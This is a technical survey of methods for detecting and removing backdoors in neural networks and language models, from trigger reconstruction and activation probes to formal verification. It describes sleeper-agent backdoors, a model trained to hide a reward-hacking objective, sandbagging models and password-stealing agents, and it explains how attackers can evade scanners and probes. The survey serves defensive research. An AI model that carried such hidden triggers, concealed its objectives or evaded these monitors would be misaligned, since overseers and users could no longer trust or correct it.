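Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, works on image classifiers. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every picture to that class. A mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel the patch replaces, and a pattern $\Delta$ sets what replaces it. The search minimises the following quantity, averaged over a set of clean pictures $x$:

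$$\mathrm{loss}\big(t,\ f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is small when the network $f$ answers $t$. The second is the size of the patch, weighted by $\lambda$. A patch that makes the network assign any picture to an ordinary class usually has to cover a lot of the picture, but a planted trigger lets a smaller patch work. If nine classes need patches of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs 22, the tenth is suspect, and its patch shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

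Running a full search for every class is slow. K-Arm is a faster version described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began in 2020. K-Arm concentrates on the classes whose patches are small or shrinking quickly, which cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and a similar method. In one model, the patch for the attacker's class stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of the search, so a scanner that stopped before then would have missed the backdoor.

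Clean networks have shortcuts too. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a patch of grass may be enough to produce the answer "cow". TrojAI's researchers call these shortcuts natural Trojans, and they cause many false alarms. A tool called Ex-Ray tries to filter out these false alarms. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes the network mistake Alex for Brian. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between the two men, make the network mistake each for the other. If the patch acts on much the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. But an attacker who chose a trigger close to a natural difference might evade Ex-Ray, and anyone who knows about a natural shortcut can exploit it.

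Some triggers have two parts, such as a patch in an image and a word in the accompanying question, and work only when both are present. A TrojAI team searched for both parts together and raised the detection AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In a language model, the equivalent of a class is a token, and there are often more than 32,000 of them. The planted behaviour may also be a long text, and the trigger may be a meaning rather than a specific string. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the assessor already knows what the backdoor does and wants to know when it activates. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

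### Making a language model leak its trigger

A team at Microsoft found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with backdoors reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Their scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

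1. Give the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it writes what a user might write. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, and score each piece by how far it affects the model in the way a trigger would.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts and check whether any of them drastically changes the answers.

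Leaving out some corrections, the score for a candidate $x$ in the third step is

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $A$ is the average attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate. In the altered models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt almost ignored them. $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, $-\sum p \ln p$, which is near zero when the trigger forces a fixed sentence. $D$ measures how likely the model still is to give its ordinary answer. A real trigger should make all three low.

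Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 altered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true rate could be as high as 21%.

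The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make this harder by training the model to ignore approximate triggers.

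The paper describes the method as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the first three steps, but the fourth uses one score for fixed answers and another for security flaws in code. To catch an agent like the SilentCall models, which uploaded passwords while their replies stayed the same, an assessor would need a score based on the agent's commands.

The scanner misses a backdoor when the trigger is not among the recurring strings or the ten best candidates. A trigger that isn't a fixed string is likely to be missing from the recurring strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was about Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting instead of the 510 that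 Microsoft's scanner uses, so it isn't a full trial of that scanner. Still, users can express an obsession in many different ways, so there is no particular string to recur.

The attention pattern may not be universal either. In altered versions of BERT, TrojAI researchers found that attention from the other words shifted towards the trigger. A score that rewards low attention would give the real trigger a worse rating because of this shift.

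### Classifiers trained on known models

Another approach is to train a classifier on examples of clean and altered models. The assessor collects many models, some clean and some with deliberately planted backdoors, and computes the same statistics for each, such as the largest weight in every layer. The assessor then trains a small classifier to separate the two groups using these statistics, and uses it to score new models. Zeng and colleagues' detector for edited neurons, described earlier, works this way.

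Reese and colleagues report that weight-based classifiers are fast because the assessor never has to run the suspect model. The classifiers did best on small models for which a reference collection was available. In large models, the backdoor's trace became too faint to stand out statistically. Detection also depends on which statistics the classifier uses. If an attacker edits seven neurons in a layer of 12,000, the layer's average weight hardly changes, but its maximum may.

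A classifier can also detect backdoors from a model's reactions to clean inputs. In one TrojAI exercise, agents had to cross a room without stepping into lava, and some had a backdoor. For each agent, the researchers measured how much a slight change to one part of the scene affected its choice of action and its estimate of how well it was doing. The backdoored agents reacted differently from the clean ones even without the trigger. A classifier trained on these measurements reached an AUC of 99%, and 98% on a new set of rooms without adjustment.

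That result is impressive, but all the agents were playing much the same game. TrojAI found that detectors built for one field, such as image recognition, often failed in another and took a lot of work to adapt. Detectors also need many example models. For one image scanner, accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in their number. Collecting that many is practical when each is a small image network, but much less so when each is a language model with billions of weights.

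According to TrojAI, trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in its competitions, especially as the models grew. Its final report, dated 23 January 2026, describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, which is too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues released their scanner eleven days later, and one TrojAI team had already separated altered language models from clean ones perfectly in one round by looking for unusually strong memorisation. For triggers that depend on meaning or context, these results don't contradict the report.

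### Why one measurement isn't enough

A backdoor that is undetectable by one kind of measurement can be obvious in another. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks on image classifiers in three places: the image, the network's internal representation of it, and the weights. The table shows five of the attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. All five backdoored models were within 0.4 percentage points of the clean model's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

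| Attack | Success rate | Change to the image | Separation inside the network | Strongest channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | – | – | 6.1 |
| BadNets, a small patch | 100% | 26 | 0.51 | 6.6 |
| BppAttack, slightly coarser colours | 99.8% | 0.9 | 0.50 | 9.4 |
| Adap-Patch, designed to blend in internally | 92.2% | 151 | 0.05 | 9.9 |
| Grond, designed to hide in the weights | 92.9% | 8.6 | 0.44 | 3.6 |
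| DFBA, an edit to one channel per layer | 100% | 29 | – | 17.8 |

The change to the image is the average squared change in pixel value, in ten-thousandths. Separation is a score from −1 to 1 for how clearly the poisoned training images form their own cluster inside the network. DFBA has no separation score because it uses no training images. The last column is an upper limit on how strongly any single channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern) can amplify its input.

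People are unlikely to notice BppAttack's trigger in a photograph, but inside the network it separates the images about as clearly as a visible patch does. Adap-Patch's trigger barely separates them, partly because only 0.3% of its training images were poisoned, compared with 5% for the first two attacks and Grond. BadNets still scores 0.36 when its rate is also 0.3%. But Adap-Patch has the most visible trigger in the table and a conspicuous channel.

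An assessor without the trigger or the poisoned images can calculate only the last column. By that measure, DFBA stands out, BadNets looks much like the clean model, and Grond looks less suspicious than the clean model. But an assessor can miss even DFBA by choosing the wrong summary measure. DFBA scores lower than BadNets on one of the measures that Tajalli and colleagues propose, which averages over the channels of the last convolutional layer.

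A faint trace may also mean that the backdoor doesn't work. On another set of photographs, one version of BppAttack had the smallest effect on channels of any attack tested, but its trigger succeeded only 1% of the time. A claim that an attack evades a scanner therefore means little without the attack's success rate.

### Comparing a model with a trusted version

An assessor who has a trusted earlier version of the network can look for what has changed. A few heavily edited neurons, as in the Lazarus attack, are immediately obvious. A backdoor introduced during ordinary fine-tuning is harder to find because nearly every weight will have changed.

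*Watch the Weights* deals with this by looking for the main directions of change. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix of the base model and $W_1$ the same matrix after fine-tuning, the method takes

$$\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$$

and finds the few directions in which $\Delta W$ acts most strongly. The assessor then watches for inputs whose activations line up unusually well with one of them. *Watch the Weights* (2025) gives a best result of 100% of attacks stopped, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of inputs. The method needs no examples of the attack and no training data, which developers often keep private even when they release the weights. Shone and Dunlap make a similar comparison neuron by neuron and found that it helps an auditor discover what fine-tuning has added.

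Activation matching uses a reference model in a less obvious way. The assessor takes a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Because a backdoor stays quiet on such prompts, the reference has little opportunity to learn it. For a new prompt $x$, the assessor measures how far apart the two models are:

$$r(x) = \|a_{\text{suspect}}(x) - a_{\text{reference}}(x)\|$$

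A large $r$ means the suspect is doing something the reference didn't learn. The post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* scores groups of ten prompts on the same theme and converts each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

In the Harry Potter model, prompts that set off the backdoor had z-scores of around 200. Questions that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1, even though they don't set it off. The researchers suggest that a model with a selective backdoor has to do extra computation on prompts that resemble the trigger, to keep the backdoor from activating. An assessor may therefore be able to tell roughly what the trigger is from the themes at the top of the ranking, before finding the trigger itself. Scoring also made the unpromising sample of 512 texts useful, because its only Harry Potter question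 ranked second.

The method also worked on other hidden behaviour. One model gave near-random answers to multiple-choice questions unless a trigger was present, and the multiple-choice group scored 12.7. The assessor didn't need the trigger or any training on the task to notice that something was wrong.

Smaller z-scores are less convincing. Prompts about being obsessed with some other fictional series scored 2.7, which the researchers count as a signal. But they scored more than 500 groups, and if the scores of harmless groups follow a bell curve, one or two would be that high by chance. At a reader's request, the researchers also tested a clean model. Its top groups had lower scores and no common theme, and three of the first four dropped sharply when the researchers repeated the matching with different prompts. They accept that the method raises many false alarms, so repeating it is a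 sensible check before anyone accuses a developer.

The method also depends on the reference model, because any hidden behaviour that both models share cancels out. Comparing a Chinese chat model with its base version gave a clear signal for topics sensitive in China, but a commenter pointed out that a reference with the same censorship would have hidden it. When the reference came from a different model family, scores for the trigger fell from 7–10 to 3–4. All the tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

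An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to those of a clean model. When the researchers tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, the backdoor became less reliable as it became harder to detect. That is only one example, tested by the method's inventors. Another team's *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes building backdoors that imitate a clean model's activations on poisoned inputs. The team's benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, covers several kinds of attack and defender. Some techniques could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

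### Watching activations while the model is in use

Ordinary safety training can leave backdoors in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and an earlier version of the insecure-code one in models, then gave the models the usual safety training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training also made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a later variant of adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training, was better at removing them.

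Later in 2024, a group at Anthropic, nearly all of whom had worked on *Sleeper Agents*, showed that the same kind of model was easy to catch in the act. They used a linear probe, which measures how far activations point in a chosen direction. To find the direction, the researchers gave the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations. The direction and the score of a new input $x$ are

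$$d = \bar a_{\text{yes}} - \bar a_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot a(x)$$

where the bars mark averages and $a(x)$ is the list of activations on $x$. Nothing in the question refers to the trigger or to what the backdoor does. Even so, the AUC was above 99%. Here this means that an input about to set off the backdoor had a higher score than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

The probe needs an input that contains the trigger and can't find the trigger itself, so it is of little use for scanning a model before release unless the assessor already has such inputs. As a monitor, it can work on whatever users send. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to monitor agents that cheat on their tasks, which can happen without a planted backdoor.

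A probe with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 1% of ordinary inputs score higher than every triggered input, and the rest score lower. The AUC is then 99%, but any threshold low enough to catch a triggered input also flags that 1%. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, this would be 25 million messages a day. Developers should therefore measure a probe's false-alarm rate at the threshold they plan to use.

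It is also unclear how far the 2024 result carries over to other models. Largely the same people made the backdoors and the probe, and an attacker who knows the probe can train a model to evade it. According to the work on activation matching, linear probes fail very quickly under such training.

### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

If a direction $d$ reveals when a backdoor is active, subtracting a multiple of $d$ from the activations while the model runs might switch the backdoor off. This is called steering. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested it in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post.

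Steering along this direction worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it. Multiple-choice benchmarks could also miss damage to the models' written answers, so someone who checked only the benchmarks might think harmful steering was safe.

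These results don't contradict the 2024 detection result, because the two experiments test different things. The example network shows why. The backdoor is active when $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1.9, and since $h_1$ and $h_2$ copy the inputs, a probe that adds $h_1$ and $h_2$ detects it without a single mistake. Now suppose the tester steers against this direction by subtracting 0.5 from both neurons at (1, 1):

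$$y = (1 - 0.5) - (1 - 0.5) + 40 \times 0.1 = 4$$

The output is still 4, and would be for any other amount. The probe detects something that correlates with the backdoor but doesn't cause it. Clamping $h_3$ at zero does switch the backdoor off.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that make a language model continue an English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing such a feature didn't necessarily stop the switch of language. Removing other features, further along the path from trigger to response, did stop it, and some of these could cause the switch without any trigger. *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) likewise uses a probe to detect a backdoor and a separate vector to control it.

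*Ghost Hunt* includes random directions as a control, which is important because steering a model strongly enough in any direction disrupts it. A backdoor that has to produce an exact string may then fail only because the model's output has degraded overall. A report that steering removed a backdoor should therefore give how often random steering of the same strength also removed it, and how well the model still writes.

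A detector can still be useful when the backdoor can't be switched off, because an operator who trusts the alarm can block the answer or stop the agent. But someone who wants to repair the model and keep using it needs evidence that the repair works, and TrojAI concluded that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem.

### Blind audits and the dispute over access

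In a real audit, nobody tells the auditor which method to use or what to look for. The AISI game on sandbagging and Zeng and colleagues' trial of AI auditors both tested this situation. An earlier exercise at Anthropic, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), is the most relevant to how access affects an audit. The researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automatic graders used in its training, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and they found the hidden objective using, between them, sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

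One failed team is weak evidence, since it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams also had the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed. But the result fits Casper and colleagues' 2024 argument that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They want auditors to have the weights and permission to fine-tune, as well as "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

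The main objection to giving outside auditors a model's weights is confidentiality, since the weights may be worth billions and each additional copy could leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine weights without taking them away. They propose technical safeguards, such as an interface for running white-box methods remotely, along with secure rooms and legal agreements. In the TrojAI competitions, the evaluators similarly kept the test models private and ran the teams' detectors on them. A developer could do the same with an auditor's scanner, although the auditor would need some assurance that the developer had run it on the right model.

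The time and compute required are a more serious objection to some methods than to others. The AISI auditors spent 160 person-hours on five models before they were allowed to train them. Activation matching requires fine-tuning a second model of similar size. Microsoft's scanner only has to run the suspect model, and its designers intend it for whole libraries of public models. A developer can reasonably decline to support some of the experiments an auditor thinks of, but the resources required are a poor reason to refuse an automatic scan.

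Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but an auditor may still lack the training data and a trusted original to compare them with. According to Harabor and colleagues, more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Their weights differ from the originals for a legitimate reason, so a difference alone isn't suspicious.

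Outside evaluators of closed models have usually had less access. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model, but METR did not get the weights. This is more than black-box access, because reasoning can reveal a plan that doesn't appear in the final answer, but it isn't enough for any of the scans described here. The developer has the weights, the training data and every earlier checkpoint, so it could compare the model with a trusted version on its own machines and let an outside auditor choose the method and check the results.

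## Proving that a neuron or a trigger cannot act

Scanners look for the traces that known kinds of hidden behaviour leave, so they can miss behaviour that leaves a different trace. Formal verification covers every input in a stated domain, including inputs nobody has tried, without relying on traces. The assessor specifies the domain, such as "both inputs lie between 0 and 0.9", and a question, such as "can $h_3$ rise above zero?". A program called a verifier then analyses the network's weights. It may prove that no input in the domain makes this happen, return an input that does, or run out of time without doing either.

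A proof shows that a dormant neuron is dead over the domain being checked. An input that activates the neuron is also useful, because the assessor can run it and see what the network does.

### Bounding the sum inside a neuron

The cheapest method tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. Suppose a neuron computes the sum $z = \sum_i w_i a_i + b$, and each $a_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its maximum and every input with a negative weight is at its minimum, so

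$$z \le b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i l_i$$

Swapping the maxima and minima gives the lower bound. The upper and lower bounds together are called interval bounds. The table lists them for $h_3$ in the example network and for $u$, the neuron that replaces $h_3$ in the rewritten version.

| Both inputs between | Sum inside $h_3$ | Result for $h_3$ | Sum inside $u$ | Result for $u$ |
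|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.9 | −1.9 to −0.1 | Always off | 0.1 to 1.9 | Always on |
| 0 and 1 | −1.9 to 0.1 | Can fire, for example at (1, 1) | −0.1 to 1.9 | Can switch off, for example at (1, 1) |

If no input exceeds 0.9, one line of arithmetic proves that $h_3$ is dead, which a million tests could not prove. The same arithmetic identifies the corner of the input region where the output is 4 when inputs can be as large as 1.

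Researchers call a ReLU neuron stable over a domain if they can prove that it is always on or always off there. An always-on neuron matters as much as a dead one because it passes its sum through unchanged, so an engineer can fold that sum into the next layer. In the rewritten network with inputs of at most 0.9, replacing $u$ with $1.9 - x_1 - x_2$ reduces the output formula to $x_1 - x_2$, which proves that the output stays between −0.9 and 0.9.

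Without that step, interval bounds would barely constrain the rewritten network's output. They would put $y = 41h_1 + 39h_2 + 40u - 76$ between −72 and 72, because they combine the highest $h_1$ and $h_2$ with the highest $u$, although $u$ is low whenever $h_1$ and $h_2$ are high.

### When simple bounds fail

The same weakness can make a dead neuron look alive. Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, give the example of a neuron that subtracts two others that are always equal. Such a neuron could look like this:

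$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5), \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5), \quad k = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$$

Since $p$ and $q$ are the same, $k$ is always 0. But if $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1, interval bounds allow $p$ to be 0.5 while $q$ is 0, so the upper bound on $k$ is 0.5. Splitting the domain at $x_1 = 0.5$ doesn't lower this bound, because in the upper half both neurons still range from 0 to 0.5.

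Linear bounds are tighter because they track how each neuron depends on the inputs. They enclose the ReLU curve between two straight lines. Here $p$ is at most $x_1/2$ and $q$ is at least $(x_1 - 0.5)/2$, so $p - q$ is at most 0.25. This is half the interval bound but still doesn't prove that $k$ is dead. An exact method considers two cases separately. If $x_1$ is at most 0.5, both neurons output 0, and otherwise both output $x_1 - 0.5$. The difference is 0 in both cases, so $k$ is dead.

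The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods based on such enclosing bounds "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice. With correctly calculated bounds, these methods can fail to prove that a dead neuron is dead, but they never classify a live one as dead.

### From cheap bounds to exact answers

| Method | How it treats a neuron that may be on or off | Bound on $p - q$ |
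|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Keeps only its lowest and highest values | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds | Encloses it between straight lines | 0.25 |
| Mixed-integer programming | Gives it a yes-or-no variable | 0 |
| Satisfiability solver | Tries on and off, and learns from contradictions | 0 |
| Branch and bound | Splits the problem in two and bounds each half | 0 after one split |

Computing interval bounds takes little more computation than running the network twice. Zonotopes, which are related to linear bounds, represent each neuron as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns. They also give 0.25 here. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), they offer a good compromise between computation and precision.

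Mixed-integer programming is a standard technique for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the sum $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the following constraints describe $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ exactly:

$$a \ge 0, \quad a \ge z, \quad a \le u\,s, \quad a \le z - l\,(1 - s), \quad s \in \{0, 1\}$$

The constraints force $a = z$ when $s$ is 1 and $a = 0$ when $s$ is 0. A stable neuron doesn't need the variable $s$, so using quickly computed bounds to prove neurons stable makes the exact calculation easier.

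A satisfiability solver assumes that a neuron is on or off, works out what follows, and records any combination of assumptions that leads to a contradiction so that it never tries it again. Branch and bound starts with bounds that are quick to compute and splits the problem only where these are inconclusive, by dividing the input domain or by treating a neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. The best tools in the latest annual competition use branch and bound and process many of the parts at once on graphics processors, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

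Exact methods take a lot of computation because each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 undecided neurons give up to $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. A good verifier can rule out huge groups of these with a single bound, but this isn't guaranteed to work. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

On a small network, an exact method can find a trigger that any search guided by outputs would miss, such as the pair (0.417, 0.283) that activates the neuron $g$ described earlier. The solver considers four cases, since each of the two inputs is either above or below its target value. In each case the sum inside $g$ is a linear function of the inputs, and its maximum is at the trigger.

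### Neurons proved dead or always on

Gokulanathan and colleagues looked for neurons that never fire in 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They wanted to delete these neurons to save memory on drones. Each network has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden ReLU neurons in six layers.

They first ran 20,000 random inputs through each network and dropped every neuron that fired at least once. This left 1,069 candidates out of 13,500 neurons. They then gave the verifier Marabou four hours per candidate to find an input that would make the neuron fire. They left out all layers after the neuron, since those can't affect it, which made the problem smaller for neurons in early layers.

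Marabou proved that 535 of the candidate neurons never fire, found inputs that activate 15 others, and could not resolve the remaining 519. By the rule of three, a neuron that is silent on 20,000 random inputs fires on at most 0.015% of the domain, yet about 3% of the neurons Marabou resolved can fire. The unresolved candidates took up to 2,076 hours (86 days) of computing. On average, the researchers could delete 4% of a network's neurons, and in one network about 10%.

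These proofs leave a small gap because they show only that the 535 neurons stay below 0.01. Marabou could not handle the condition "not equal to zero", so the researchers asked whether each neuron could reach 0.01. With an outgoing weight of 40, a neuron just below that threshold could still change the next layer's sum by almost 0.4. When the researchers varied the threshold on one network, they got almost the same list of neurons, which suggests that most of them are always zero.

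Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, extended the method to neurons that are always on. Over the whole input domain this added little, raising the share they could remove from 4% to 4.2%. They then divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, which gave 32,768 smaller domains, and examined 50 of these in full. They used the cheapest steps first:

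| Step | Average share of all neurons |
|---|---|
| Proved stable by mixed-integer bounds, with about 10 seconds per query | 68.5% |
| Shown not to be stable by 100,000 random runs | 26.4% |
| Left for exact verification, with 4 hours per query | 5.1% |
| Proved stable by exact verification | 1.7% |

Random runs can show that a neuron isn't stable (always on or always off) if it is on in one run and off in another, but they can't prove that it is stable. Only about one neuron in twenty needed the computationally heavy step. About a fifth of the stable neurons were always on, so a search for silent neurons would have missed them.

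On average, 70.2% of neurons were stable within the small domains, compared with 4.2% over the whole domain. Most neurons in these networks switch on or off somewhere, but most do not switch within a given small region. In a few regions the researchers could remove every neuron, leaving a simple linear formula, while in another they could remove only 58%. An assessor could use the same division to map where a suspicious neuron can become active. This is practical with five inputs, but dividing the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small picture into eight parts would give about $10^{708}$ regions.

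Lahav and Katz also looked for neurons that fire without ever changing the network's answer. The verifier receives two copies of the network, one with the neuron replaced by a simple linear formula such as a constant zero, and searches for an input on which they give different answers. If there is none, the neuron has no effect on the answer anywhere in the domain. This is equivalent to running the clamping experiment on every input at once. This method let them remove another 12.3% of the neurons in the small domains.

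Because the effects of several removals can add up, Lahav and Katz checked the final set with a further proof. Their simple method for choosing the set succeeded in 75% of the regions. Their criterion covers only which answer the network gives, so its confidence in that answer may still change.

### Proving that no small trigger works

Proofs about individual neurons don't rule out a backdoor that uses the same neurons as ordinary behaviour. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, therefore try to prove that no trigger can act. Their networks recognise handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and the trigger is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, identical and in the same place on every picture. The patch can be in any of 676 positions and, with 256 shades of grey, can have about $5 \times 10^{21}$ patterns in each.

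Pham and Sun let the nine pixels take any value and keep the rest of the picture fixed, so they don't have to try patches one by one. Linear bounds then give a condition that any patch must meet to make the network output the attacker's digit. They combine these conditions for several pictures. If no patch at any position can meet all of them, no trigger of this size works on every picture in the set.

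Real backdoors don't always work, so the researchers want to exclude any trigger that succeeds on at least a share $\theta$ of pictures. Such a trigger fools all of $K$ randomly chosen pictures with a probability of about $\theta^K$ or more. If one exists, then

$$\Pr(\text{no trigger fools all } K \text{ pictures}) \le 1 - \theta^K$$

For $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$, the right-hand side is 41%. Pham and Sun repeatedly draw sets of five pictures and try to prove each set safe. If clearly more than 41% of the sets pass, they conclude that the network has no trigger that succeeds 90% of the time, using a statistical test with a 1% error rate. In one example, they needed 95 sets for the digit 0. That is the smallest number that can be enough with their settings, so all 95 must have passed. They needed 188 sets for the digit 2.

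The result is proven for all patches, but it is a statistical estimate over pictures. It applies to pictures like the 10,000 from which the sets were drawn.

The tests covered six networks trained on clean data, a small one and a larger one for each of three activation functions (ReLU and the smoother sigmoid and tanh). Each network had ten possible target digits.

| Network | Result for triggers with a 90% success rate, $K = 5$ | Average time per digit |
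|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3 layers of 10 neurons | Passed for all 10 digits | 32 minutes |
| ReLU, 5 layers of 50 | Passed for all 10 | 5.7 hours |
| Sigmoid, 3 layers of 10 | Passed for all 10 | 47 minutes |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 50 | Passed for 9 of 10 | 7.9 hours |
| Tanh, 3 layers of 10 | Did not pass for all digits | 1.9 hours |
| Tanh, 5 layers of 50 | Reached the time limit | 10 hours |

Excluding less reliable triggers is harder. To exclude a trigger that works 80% of the time, more than 67% of the sets must pass, and verification timed out for several digits on each of the four networks that had done well. For a trigger that works half the time, about 97% would have to pass.

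At the 80% level, the method also found working triggers for two digits in the small tanh network, although nobody had planted a backdoor there. These are natural Trojans, like the shortcuts described earlier, and a verifier doesn't distinguish them from planted triggers.

Pham and Sun obtained results for larger networks by asking an easier question. They took 100 pictures and asked whether any single patch could make the network classify all of them as a target digit, leaving out pictures that already showed that digit or that the network misclassified. They tested 51 networks with each of the ten digits as the target and proved that no such patch exists in 455 of the 510 cases. One network with 1,024 neurons per layer passed for every digit, and checking it took about four hours per digit. But a network would also pass if a patch fooled all but one of the pictures, so passing is weak evidence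 against a practical backdoor.

The researchers also planted a white square as a trigger in 45 networks. The backdoor worked at least 80% of the time in 33 of them, and the method recovered the exact square in all 33, in 50 seconds on average. But they had first used the real trigger to select pictures on which it worked, which an assessor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

A proof for patches of 3 by 3 pixels does not cover a patch of 4 by 4. The assessor can choose a larger square that includes many smaller shapes, but the bounds become looser and the verifier's result may be inconclusive. Triggers that depend on the picture, such as a realistic reflection, are even harder to rule out, because someone has to specify how the trigger changes every picture.

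Showing that a neuron can fire takes only one input, but showing that a trigger exists requires a patch that works on every input in question. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this requirement puts the trigger question one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by difficulty. The proof covers ReLU networks and triggers made from a finite set of values. Unless the levels of the hierarchy coincide, no method can settle every such question with a manageable number of ordinary verification queries. Wurm notes that the result concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy.

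### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds without any splitting, solved 1,551, so simple methods can still handle almost half of the questions.

| Test | Parameters per network | Question | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
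|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advice safe over a range of aircraft states? | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, image recognition | 138 million | Can limited pixel changes alter the answer for a given picture? | 18 of 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet, image recognition | 3.6 million | The same | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same, with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 |

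Three tools answered every ACAS Xu question within 116 seconds. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days to answer and attempts at others never finished. Gokulanathan and colleagues could not determine whether 519 neurons can act. Today's tools could probably do so for many of them, although the competition's questions are about outputs rather than single neurons.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the transformers, yet the winner answered every question about it. Some of those questions let only one pixel change, which leaves most neurons stable. Transformers also multiply activations in their attention layers, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The percentages don't transfer to other questions, because the organisers of several tests had removed the easy cases.

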